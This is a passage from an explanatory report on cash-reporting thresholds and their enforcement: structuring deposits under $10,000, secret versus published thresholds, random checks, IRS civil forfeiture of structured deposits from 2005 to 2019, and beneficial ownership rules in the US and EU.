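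The British Virgin Islands introduced a $1,000 threshold during the study, on July 10. Nershi looked at the trades in a $500 range around it, where an even spread would put 2% in each $10 band. The share in the band just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 for Ethereum, compared with unregulated exchanges. There was no similar rise below $500 or $1,500. Nershi had only a few days of earlier data and did not know when the exchanges started checking, so this result is weaker than a normal before-and-after comparison.

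The check was free, and customers had to pass it only once. Some who avoided it were probably criminals, while others may just have wanted privacy. The bunching persisted even though the exchanges had a duty to watch for such patterns. A published threshold makes splitting easier to spot, but spotting it helps only if someone then acts.

### Leaks and probing

Bank employees have helped criminals launder money, so a secret threshold can leak. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They examined two types of transaction from 2019, about 50,000 of one and 250,000 of the other, and found no excess of transactions below the bank's secret thresholds, which would have suggested splitting.

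In simulations, the test consistently detected splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions. When it affected 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller set, where that meant about 50 transactions, and detected it in the larger set under two of three settings. The bank later retired one of the thresholds, and the amounts customers moved did not change detectably. A widespread leak therefore seems unlikely, but a few well-informed customers could have gone undetected, especially if they stayed far below the threshold.

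This fits the idea that secrecy prevents bunching, although Danish bank customers and cryptocurrency traders differ in many other ways.

Someone without an informant can probe for a limit by attempting payments of different amounts. If software refuses every payment above a fixed amount, each result narrows the range in which the limit can lie. When each attempt halves that range, ten attempts locate a limit between $0 and $1,000 to within about a dollar. A secret limit that blocks payments therefore stays secret only if the bank also restricts attempts, for instance by locking the card after several refusals. Setting different limits for different customers also helps, because a limit found on one account may not apply to another.

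Alerts are much harder to probe because the customer sees the payment go through whether or not an analyst has opened a case.

A field trial in Chile found that people can learn from enforcement itself. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries service to randomly vary the timing and frequency of inspections at street markets. They then sent "mystery shoppers", who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

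Inspections on a predictable schedule did not work because vendors hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed that fishermen had caught it legally in August. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner. Less frequent, unpredictable visits reduced sales substantially. By analogy, a bank that often refuses payments, and always for the same reason, gives a fraudster more chances to work out its rule. The analogy is weaker for alerts, because vendors could see the inspectors but a fraudster may not see an alert.

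### When an announced rule works better

Secrecy can also waste scarce enforcement. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that police should announce their locations when there are few officers, and keep them secret when there are many or when fines are high.

Suppose speeding is worth $30 to a driver and the fine is $200, so drivers slow down only if the chance of a fine is above 15%. If the police can catch 5% of speeders across all roads, everyone speeds. If they announce that they will patrol only a quarter of the roads, the chance of a fine on those roads rises to 20% and drivers slow down there. But if the fine were $700, a 5% chance would deter drivers on every road, and announcing the locations would only encourage speeding on the roads without patrols.

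Italy tried something similar with small businesses. Its tax agency predicted each firm's revenue and told the firm the figure before it filed. A firm that declared at least that much was exempt from one type of audit. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, modelled the choice these firms face. A firm's expected gain from hiding an amount e is

τe(1 − pγ) − c(e)

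where τ is the tax rate, p is the chance of an audit, γ is the multiple of the evaded tax that a caught firm pays, and c(e) is the cost of hiding the money.

In this invented example, the tax rate is 25%, a caught firm pays twice the tax it evaded, and hiding e euros costs e²/400,000 euros. The agency predicts earnings of €80,000 for each of two firms, which actually earn €100,000 and €140,000. The firms would declare the following amounts.

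| True income | Secret rule: both firms expect a 10% chance of an audit | Published rule: 20% chance below €80,000, none at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 |
| €140,000 | €100,000 | €90,000 |
| Total declared | €160,000 | €170,000 |

The smaller firm declares more to escape the audit, and the larger one declares less because it knows it is safe. Publishing the rule raises the total declared in this example, but would lower it if larger firms outnumbered smaller ones by more than two to one.

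Di Gregorio and colleagues studied more than 26 million filings from 2007 to 2016 and found that they bunched strongly at the threshold. From 2011, Italy gradually extended the protection for firms that met their target and promised closer attention to those that did not. Firms already above the threshold became relatively less compliant and those below it more so, as the model predicts. Over six years, average reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2%. Italy never tried secret thresholds, so the conclusion that publishing them worked better depends on the model. An earlier draft, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), estimated that declared revenues were 6.3% to 7.7% higher than they would have been with secret thresholds.

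This result doesn't transfer directly to cash reports. An Italian firm that responds to the threshold declares more income, as the tax agency wants, whereas a depositor who responds to the $10,000 threshold deprives the Treasury of a report. Publishing a threshold makes more sense when its designer wants people to stay on the right side of it, as with a spending cap for an employee or an AI agent, while secrecy makes more sense when the threshold exists to detect people who want to stay hidden.

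### Secret alerts and random checks under a public limit

A bank can combine published and secret thresholds. It might publish a limit of $5,000 a day on transfers from an account, refuse anything above it, and use secret alert rules to select some smaller transfers for analysts to review. Even if the alert rules leak, nobody can send more than $5,000 a day from one account. An honest customer loses little by not knowing the alert rules as long as an alert leads only to a review. If an alert also froze the account, the customer would have good reason to want to know the rules.

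The bank can also check some payments at random. Nershi proposes this for cryptocurrency exchanges, with a probability that depends on the size of the transaction. If each payment has an independent chance q of a check, the chance of at least one check in n payments is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the bank checks each payment with probability q = 5%, someone who makes one payment has a 5% chance of a check, but someone who splits a sum into 50 payments has a 92% chance of at least one. If the probability instead rises by 1% for every $100, a single $900 payment has a 9% chance of a check, and nine $100 payments have a combined chance of 8.6%. Splitting then makes almost no difference, and the bank doesn't have to work out which payments belong together. The check must have consequences, though, because random selection achieves little if a customer can abandon a payment when the bank asks for identification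 and try again an hour later.

The bank can publish the probability that it will check a payment and keep secret only which payments it selects. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game automated decisions, shows why publishing the probability matters. An announced check deters cheating if its probability times the penalty is at least as large as the gain. For a gain of $500 and a penalty of $10,000, that means checking one case in 20. If the probability is secret, people act on their own estimate of it, so a bank that checks 5% of payments may deter nobody if customers believe it checks 1%.

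*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) uses similar reasoning to find the cheapest audit policy. If a caught evader pays five times the evaded tax, auditing one return in five is enough to deter evasion, and more audits would waste money. The authority then audits some groups of taxpayers at that rate and never audits the others. This works in theory because taxpayers know the rule and the authority enforces it as announced. However, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which examines how the US tax agency selects audits, notes that there is little evidence on whether taxpayers know the audit rate, and that studies disagree on how much audits deter. It also argues that broad deterrence needs some randomness, since people who know they will never face an audit may stop complying.

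Enforcement can also vary over time. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and found support for the theory in Belgian speeding data.

Random checks treat identical customers differently, but only by chance, so the bank can't single out people it dislikes. Penalties carry a greater risk of unfairness. In the model of automated decisions, a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations would save money by checking almost nobody and imposing unlimited penalties on those it caught. A cap on penalties prevents this, but the firm then has to check more often.

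### What a bank may tell a customer about its suspicions

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking agencies on September 2, gives three reasons for keeping suspicious activity reports secret, even from the customers they concern. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage institutions from reporting and endanger the people who file. Secrecy also makes it harder to test a bank with unusual deposits, because the tester never learns which ones the bank reported.

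This secrecy made some banks unsure what they could tell customers. In 2025 the agencies requested comments on payment fraud, especially check fraud, and some respondents asked how to explain an investigation or a closed account without breaking the law.

The joint statement separates the report from the facts behind it. As long as a bank does not reveal that a SAR exists, it may discuss the underlying transactions, including their dates, amounts and parties. It may also:

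- say that a delay, restriction or account closure may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity;
- explain that it rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud;
- warn a customer that they may be acting as a money mule, someone who moves criminal money through an account for someone else.

The bank can therefore mention to the customer all three $8,000 deposits she made on consecutive days. She may guess that the bank has filed a SAR, especially if she knows the rules, but Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* explains that such a guess does not by itself make the conversation an unauthorised disclosure.

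The statement changes no law, and it permits these conversations without requiring them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) notes that the agencies connect it to the dispute over "debanking", the closing of customers' accounts for what critics consider unfair reasons. A customer who hears which transfers worried the bank, and not only that it has closed her account, can respond with specific evidence such as an invoice or a bill of sale.

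Questions can also alert wrongdoers. Dennis Hastert began structuring his withdrawals only after bank staff questioned him.

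## The seizure of structured deposits, 2005 to 2019

Until October 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often seized the money in a business's bank account because the business kept its deposits below $10,000. Agents usually seized the money before asking the owner for an explanation, partly so that nobody could move it first. Few of these owners faced criminal charges.

### How civil forfeiture works

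Forfeiture means that the government permanently takes property connected with a crime. A court orders criminal forfeiture when it sentences someone. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, which is why one structuring case is named *United States v. $62,936.04 in U.S. Currency*. The government does not have to convict or even charge anyone in a civil case.

To keep the money, the government must show that a crime took place, including that the owner knew of the reporting rule and meant to evade it. But it only has to show that this is more likely than not, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence made structuring 60% likely, the government could keep the money but should not be able to send the owner to prison.

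TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, describes the usual steps:

1. An agent gives a judge a sworn statement that lists the cash transactions. If the judge finds probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a crime took place, the judge signs a seizure warrant.
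2. The agent serves the warrant on the bank and takes the money.
3. Agents interview the owner, usually on the same day.
4. The IRS notifies the owner that it intends to keep the money. An owner who does not respond in time loses it without a hearing.
5. An owner who disputes the accusation files a claim, and prosecutors then have 90 days to start a court case. An owner who accepts it can instead petition for leniency. Under the IRS's formula for petitions, the penalty started at 10% of the structured amount and could rise or fall with the circumstances.

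The government could generally seize up to the total the owner had structured, which was often more than the account held. A shop that deposited $9,000 a week to avoid reports would have structured $468,000 in a year, so agents could take its whole balance, including the money for that week's wages.

Forfeited money went into a Treasury fund that helps pay for law enforcement, and state and local police who took part in a case could receive up to 80% of the proceeds. By September 2015, the government had kept $57.5 million from civil structuring seizures made in the previous four fiscal years, and had approved $25.3 million of it for other agencies, nearly all state or local. Critics say this arrangement gives agencies a reason to seize too much, although these figures can't show how often it influenced a decision.

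### The evidence behind the warrants

TIGTA examined warrant applications and similar documents from 235 investigations. Most of the evidence in them came from bank records.

| What the documents included | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Cash transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several cash transactions on one day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees | 40% |
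| Same-day transactions that the bank had added up and reported | 37% |
| Some cash transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| Interviews with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. An owner who splits a deposit within one day may be trying to avoid a report without knowing that the bank adds the parts together. But an owner who sometimes deposits more than $10,000 at once does not seem very concerned about reports.

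The bank employees' recollections could be stronger evidence, for instance if a teller remembered a customer taking back some cash to avoid a report. In most investigations, however, the judge had no such evidence and knew nothing of the owner's reasons.

### A supermarket, a restaurant and a dairy

Terry Dehko and his daughter Sandy Thomas ran Schott's Supermarket in Fraser, Michigan. Their insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so they deposited cash before the store held more than that. The IRS audited the supermarket and found nothing wrong, then later seized $35,651 from its account without charging either of them with a crime.

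To stay open, the family negotiated with creditors and used their personal savings. They refused the IRS's offer to return 20% of the money. *Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman, 2015) reports that they got their money back after almost a year, once the government had missed a procedural deadline. The report comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture and represented the family for free.

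The firm also represented Carole Hinders, who had run a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for almost 40 years. In August 2013 the IRS took $32,821, all the money in the restaurant's account. It accused her only of structuring, which she said she had never heard of. The IRS agreed to return the money about a year and a half later.

Randy and Karen Sowers, who owned a creamery in Maryland, recovered only part of their money. They earned cash at farmers' markets, and a bank teller told them that deposits above $10,000 required a special form. They began making smaller deposits to avoid the paperwork. In 2011 the IRS seized $62,936. Facing high legal costs, they accepted a settlement that returned $33,436 and let the government keep $29,500.

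If the Dehko family was guarding against theft, as they said, and not avoiding a report, they were innocent. The Sowerses came closer to admitting the offense, because they said they kept their deposits small so that the bank would not have to file the form.

### Seizure records and the 2017 audit

Carpenter and Salzman obtained IRS data through a freedom-of-information request. In fiscal years 2005 to 2012, the agency made 2,501 seizures for suspected structuring, worth $242.6 million in total. The annual number rose from 114 to 639. Half of the seizures were for less than about $34,000, and 86% were civil.

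Forfeitures took 356 days on average, and 460 days if they went through a civil court. Owners who got their money back could wait much longer. In May 2012, the IRS seized more than $446,000 from the Hirsch brothers, who supplied candy and cigarettes to convenience stores on Long Island. It did not agree to return the money until January 2015, and because the government never filed a forfeiture case, the brothers had no chance to argue their side before a judge.

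In 31% of seizures, the IRS kept nothing. The data do not show why the government gave the money back, so 31% is not necessarily the share of owners who were innocent. Prosecutors may have decided that some cases against guilty owners were too weak to win.

In just over a third of the seizures, the IRS used civil forfeiture and recorded no suspicion of any crime except structuring. In another 48%, it also used civil forfeiture but cited a law that covers money hidden for other criminal reasons. The data do not show whether the IRS ever proved those reasons.

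TIGTA could go further because its auditors read the case files. They started with 431 closed investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. They drew a random sample of 306 and dropped five that did not fit. In 278 of the remaining 301, they had enough information to judge where the money came from.

They found an illegal source or some other illegal activity in 26 cases (9%) and no evidence of either in 252 (91%). The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

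The 91% figure applies only to this group of seizures, not to everyone who structures deposits. The sample left out criminal forfeitures, which may more often have involved criminal money. Some of the 231 owners may also have evaded tax undetected, since in most of those cases TIGTA saw no sign that agents had investigated a tax crime. In the 229 interviews for which the auditors had records, 39 owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to avoid an audit."

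The interviews also suggest that many owners did commit the structuring offence. In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that larger cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying under $10,000. But some people stay under $10,000 for another reason, such as an insurance limit. And 59 owners said they did not know about any form, which would mean they were not guilty if they were telling the truth.

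The way agents conducted the interviews makes the admissions harder to interpret. In 170 cases, they told the owner about the seizure only at the end of the interview, or not at all. They advised the owner of the right to remain silent in only five cases. TIGTA thought that 54 owners had given reasonable explanations that agents could often have checked, such as insurance limits or cash withdrawals to buy inventory. It found no evidence that agents had considered the explanations of 43 of these owners.

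The settlements depended heavily on how much risk an owner would accept. One car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely deposited less than $10,000. It settled for the loss of all of the roughly $262,000 that the IRS had seized, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. In another case from the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an audit. The IRS seized $500,000 and returned $450,000 of it.

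In at least 37 of the sampled cases, the government appeared to offer not to prosecute as part of the deal. Only one of the 301 owners took her case to a court ruling, and she won because the government had filed too late. The courts therefore never decided whether any of these owners had structured their deposits, except where prosecutors also brought criminal charges.

### The government's defense

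Cronan, the Justice Department official who testified to Congress in 2018, defended the law as a way to protect the reporting system. He argued that structuring deprives investigators of information, and that terrorists and international criminal organisations often use it to hide their money. He stressed that the law punishes only people who intend to avoid the report.

Cronan also pointed to the protections for owners. A judge must find probable cause before a seizure, the same standard as for an arrest warrant. The government then bears the burden of proof in court, and an owner who loses the money can still petition for its return.

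Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, made a narrower defense in his reply to the audit. He wrote that his agents had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (quoted in Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*).

Weber was right about the statute, and TIGTA accepted that the law allowed these seizures. It objected to them because the IRS's own manual described forfeiture as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of these owners were not running one. The protections that Cronan described were also weaker in practice than on paper. Judges approved the warrants in 94% of the sampled cases, but almost never had the owner's explanation. The government's burden of proof did little to help owners who could not afford a trial.

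### The policy changes of 2014 and 2015

On October 17, 2014, the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. It announced the change eight days later, when *The New York Times* published an article about the seizures that featured Hinders and the Hirsch brothers. Structuring lawful money remained illegal, but agents would now treat it as an "indicator" of possible further crimes, according to the IRS statement reprinted on the blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

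The policy did not define exceptional circumstances, and the IRS could have reversed it at any time. TIGTA reviewed all 28 investigations with structuring seizures in fiscal year 2015. It considered the government's actions inconsistent with the policy in five and found no evidence of compliance in three more.

The Justice Department announced its own restrictions on March 31, 2015, in *Attorney General Restricts Use of Asset Forfeiture in Structuring Offenses*. Cronan explained that prosecutors must now generally charge someone with a crime before seizing structured money. They can seize it earlier if a supervisor agrees there is probable cause linking the money to other unlawful activity, or if a senior official personally finds a compelling law enforcement interest. If they lack the evidence to win at trial, they must direct the agency to return the money within seven days. They have 150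 days from the seizure to file a case.

This policy covers more agencies than the IRS policy, but it still lets prosecutors seize lawfully earned money after charging the owner with structuring alone.

### Who got their money back

In 2016 the IRS wrote to more than 1,800 people who might have an interest in money it had seized over the previous several years, and invited them to petition for its return. It received 464 petitions. According to *Written Testimony of John D. Fort* (2018), by the next head of IRS Criminal Investigation, the IRS could decide 208 of them itself because those forfeitures had never gone to court. It granted 174 of the 208 and returned $9.9 million.

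The other 256 forfeitures had gone through the courts, so the Justice Department made the final decision. The IRS recommended relief in 194 of these cases (76%). The Justice Department granted 41 petitions (16%), returned $1.9 million and refused to return $22.2 million.

Cronan said that some of the unsuccessful petitioners had convictions, had committed other crimes or had kept structuring. The department's rules also presumed that each forfeiture was valid and treated people who had structured as wrongdoers asking for leniency. The cases that reached court may have been more serious on average, but that can't explain why the two agencies disagreed so much about the same 256 petitions. Since civil cases normally went to court because the owner had filed a claim, people who had contested a seizure may have had a worse chance of a refund than people who had let the deadline pass.

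### The Taxpayer First Act of 2019

The Taxpayer First Act, which became law on July 1, 2019, made the main IRS restriction permanent and removed the exception for special circumstances. The IRS may now use civil forfeiture for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime.

After a seizure, the IRS has 30 days to look for the owners and notify them. An owner then has 30 days to request a hearing. The IRS must return the money unless a court hears both sides and finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause to believe that the deposits were structured and that the money either came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. Under these rules, the Hirsch brothers could have had a hearing within about three months.

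The Act has several gaps. It restricts only the IRS, so other agencies keep the general power to seize structured money, subject to Justice Department policy. An owner who structures deposits to hide criminal tax evasion can still lose lawfully earned money, because tax evasion is a separate crime from structuring. The Act also does not change criminal forfeiture, so a court that convicts someone only of structuring must still order them to forfeit the money involved.

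The law had not changed again by February 2026, according to the official text of *Title 31* of the U.S. Code. The 2025 edition of the Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual* still has a section on structuring.

Most of the decline in seizures came before the Act. TIGTA counted 241 investigations with civil structuring seizures in fiscal year 2012, 171 in 2014 and 22 in 2015. *Beyond Taxes*, a later Institute for Justice analysis of IRS records, found that structuring accounted for more than 25% of the agency's seizures in 2012 and 0.5% in 2019. The 2014 policy probably caused much of this decline, although the numbers were already falling.

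### What a pattern of deposits can justify

In TIGTA's sample, the pattern of deposits was fairly good evidence that an owner was deliberately staying under $10,000 but poor evidence of any other crime. If the seizures were meant to protect the reporting system, a lawful source for the money was no excuse, and the IRS's main failing was doing too little to find out whether owners had meant to avoid a report. If they were meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, as the IRS's manual stated, the agency was mostly taking money from the wrong people.

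The same pattern could still justify a closer look. If one investigation in eleven uncovers another crime, reading bank records and asking questions may be worth an IRS agent's time, and the other ten owners lose little. But emptying their accounts can leave them unable to pay their staff or suppliers. The best argument for seizing the money at once is that asking first gives a guilty owner time to move it. The 2019 Act still allows immediate seizure, but it gives the owner an early hearing at which the IRS must produce evidence of something worse than structuring.

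An early hearing can also expose weak cases that would otherwise end in a settlement. When owners gave up because a lawyer cost too much or they feared prosecution, the IRS kept the money without learning whether its suspicions were correct.

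## Finding the owner behind several accounts, 2001 to 2026

Schott's Supermarket deposited its takings into its own account, so its bank could total each day's cash without knowing who owned the store. If the family had owned two stores through separate companies, each with its own account, the bank would have had two customers and two totals. Any per-person limit has this problem, because the law treats a company as a person and one human being can own many companies. To add the companies' cash together, the bank needs to know each one's beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. It must then decide whether a shared owner is enough reason to treat the companies as one.

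### When linked companies count as one

FinCEN dealt with the second question long before it required banks to ask about owners. In a 2001 ruling, it considered the case of a Mr. Smith, the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and its own account at the same bank, and a different employee withdrew cash for each. But when one account ran short, money from the others covered the shortfall, and a single account paid the staff of all three businesses.

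FinCEN told the bank to add the withdrawals together. If each of the three employees took out $4,000 on the same day, the bank would have to report $12,000. The withdrawals counted together because Mr. Smith owned the businesses and they drew on one another's money, so they were not operating separately. His ownership would not have been enough by itself.

Banks then asked how far the ruling applied to other companies. FinCEN answered in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) that banks should presume separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop the presumption if information it gets in its ordinary work shows that they aren't. For example, the businesses might share employees and an address, one might repeatedly pay another's expenses, or the owner might keep paying personal bills from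 the business accounts.

In the guidance's example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. On the same day, an employee of A deposits $6,000 in cash into A's account and an employee of B deposits $5,000 in cash into B's. The bank has already concluded that the companies are not independent, so it files one CTR for $11,000 that names both. If A and B had separate premises, staff and money, the bank would not file a report for these deposits. It should not add them together as a precaution, because FinCEN tells banks not to aggregate the cash of businesses they have found to be independent.

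A bank may also have to add deposits together because the same person made them, even if the accounts have different owners. FinCEN gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report the $11,000 total, even if the depositor owns no part of the employer's business.

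When different people bring in the cash, a bank that doesn't know who owns companies A and B has little reason to ask whether they are one business. Learning that they share an owner gives the bank a reason to ask, but a shared owner doesn't by itself make them one business. This seems right for a woman who runs her bakery and garage separately, since a combined total would describe a pool of cash that doesn't exist. The drawback is that she can bring in up to $10,000 a day through each company without a CTR. The bank must still file a SAR if it suspects that she divided the cash to avoid a report.

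Deciding whether two companies are independent takes judgment, but once a bank has linked them, its software can add up their cash every day with little further work. FinCEN says there are no universal rules for that decision, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same pair of companies.

### Asking companies who owns them

Until 2018, US banks had no general duty to find out who owned the companies they served. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) created that duty for accounts opened from May 11, 2018. It cites a drug trafficking organisation that laundered its proceeds by using numerous shell companies (companies with little or no real business) to open accounts and hold property.

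The company must name each person who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it, such as its chief executive. The bank then verifies their identities, for which a copy of a driver's license can be enough. It usually takes the company's word about who owns it, which it may do unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

The 25% test can also miss shared ownership. If five siblings each own 20% of each of two companies, none of them has to appear on either company's form as an owner. If each company then names a different manager as the person in control, the bank will have two forms with no name in common.

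FinCEN expected even false answers to be of some use, because investigators had told it that a false name can help prove unlawful intent and lead them to accomplices. It also wanted the same rule for all institutions, because those with thorough checks feared losing customers to laxer competitors.

FinCEN estimated that the rule would cost between $153 million and $287 million a year but could not quantify its benefits. Instead, it calculated that the rule would justify itself if it reduced illicit activity, which the Treasury put at $300 billion a year, by 0.6%. That threshold is low, but the calculation gives no evidence that the rule would meet it.

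FinCEN told banks to use the new ownership information when they aggregate cash for CTRs, but it kept the presumption of independence. Bankers Compliance's *CTRs*, a blog post for bank staff, quotes FinCEN's 2018 answer that banks should presume businesses with a common owner are separate unless there is "an affirmative reason to believe otherwise". The 2016 rule therefore gave banks more companies to consider linking but did not make it easier to link them.

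### A national ownership database, 2021 to 2026

A bank's forms cover only its own customers. If one man owns six companies that each use a different bank, each bank may know about only one of them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, offered investigators a way to find all six by requiring companies to report their owners to a FinCEN database. This requirement took effect on January 1, 2024, according to Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026). The database held no payment records, so investigators could use it to see which companies shared an owner but not how much cash those companies had deposited.

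The ownership reporting rule covered American companies for little more than a year. On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the rule against US citizens or domestic companies, and on March 26 FinCEN exempted those companies (The Dispute Index, *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports*, 2026). A final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they have to name only their foreign owners, so such a company owned by an American and a Brazilian reports only the Brazilian.

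FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about anyone it reasonably believes is a US person, for instance because the entry is linked to a US passport (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

The main argument for the exemption is the burden on small firms. In 2022 Treasury officials expected reporting to cost about $85 per business, Fortune (2022) reported. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites much higher FinCEN estimates of more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion in the first two years. That is about four and a half hours and $920 for each of the 32.6 million small businesses it mentions. The $85 and $920 figures could both be right if most firms have one or two owners and file quickly, while a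 minority with complicated ownership pay lawyers thousands of dollars.

Opponents also objected on principle, because the Act made millions of people who were not suspected of anything give personal details to a federal agency that investigates crime. In June 2026, more than two dozen Republican state attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

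On October 27, 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury and FinCEN in a federal court in Oregon to bring the reports back. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that FinCEN has exempted 99.9% of businesses from a law that Congress meant to cover them, and that the records it plans to delete by February 2027 may include evidence of unsolved crimes. State investigators had wanted this information for years. NAAG's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Federal Treasury Bureau* describes an earlier letter in which 42 attorneys general asked FinCEN to let state and local agencies use the database without burdensome conditions.

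The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun the deletion, and US companies remain exempt for now.

The case for ending new reports is stronger than the case for deleting old ones. Ending them saves firms time and money, and the database covered American companies too briefly to show how many investigations it would have helped. Deletion protects people's privacy, but it doesn't recover the money firms already spent on reporting, and it would make the reports much harder to restore if the states win.

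Without the database, an investigator can still get an American company's ownership form from its bank, but must first find out which bank the company uses. Finding all of a person's companies from their name is even harder.

### The end of repeat checks at each new account

The exemption left banks' own duty to identify owners in place, but FinCEN has begun to relax that duty too. Under the 2016 rule, a company that opened a checking account in March and a savings account in April had to name its owners twice, and the bank had to verify them twice. In February 2026, a FinCEN order suspended the second check. On November 17, FinCEN proposed making the change permanent, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

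A bank would identify the owners when the company opened its first account. It would have to do so again only if it learned facts that reasonably called the earlier information into question, or if its own risk procedures required it. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File*, reports FinCEN's estimate that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year. FinCEN assumed that each of 14,554 institutions opens 1.5 such accounts on each of 250 business days, and conceded that it based the 1.5 on limited information. The total includes first accounts, which would still need a check, so the change would save fewer than 5.46 million checks a year. FinCEN did not estimate the savings in dollars.

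Asking a company again who owns it can reveal a change of ownership. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, which is true when nothing has changed. But suppose the owner of Company A buys Company B, and both already have accounts at the same bank. The old rule would have made the bank ask who owned B when B next opened an account, and the bank could have discovered the link to A. Under the proposal, the bank might not find out until something else raised doubts. Even the old rule would have missed the sale if B never opened another account, so a duty on companies to report changes of ownership would address this problem more directly.

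The proposal has two other parts, which follow an executive order on immigration and financial risk. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute. The rule would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warns banks to be careful about asking, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine their reasons.

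### Owner registers in the European Union

The EU has kept its ownership registers but restricted who can see them. A 2015 directive required each member state to set up a central register of company owners, and a 2018 directive opened the registers to the general public. In November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the public's right of access. One claimant had argued that publishing his details exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion.

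The court held that letting anyone see who owned a company seriously interfered with the owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and that the interference was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Authorities and banks kept their access. The court also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 directive gives them a right to see it.

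The European solution addresses the privacy objection better than public registers did and loses much less than deletion would. It does not reduce the cost of reporting, which was the Treasury's main complaint.

The EU also uses a 25% test. Its existing directive treats a stake of more than 25% as a sign of ownership, so four partners with exactly 25% each can all fall outside the test. Under Regulation 2024/1624, which takes effect in July 2027, a stake of exactly 25% will be enough, as it already is in the United States. For ownership through other companies, the regulation multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results. A woman who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a shop has 60% × 50% = 30% of the shop, so she counts as an owner. Someone with a smaller stake can still count if they control the company in another way.

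Member states must also keep central records of bank accounts, which financial investigators can search for the accounts a person holds or controls. These records come closer than an ownership register to solving the problem of one person with several accounts, because they cover all the banks in a country. They identify accounts and their owners but don't show payments, so investigators can't total a person's payments from them alone.

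### How accurate the registers are

The UK's public register has provided some of the best evidence, because anyone can download and analyse it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. More than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their owner, which the rules generally did not allow. Five people were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them.

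At the time, the UK's registrar did little to verify what companies submitted. Since November 2025 it has required new directors and owners to prove their identity, with a year's transition for existing ones. This should remove most of the infants from the register, but like an American bank's check, it confirms that a person exists, not that the person owns the company.

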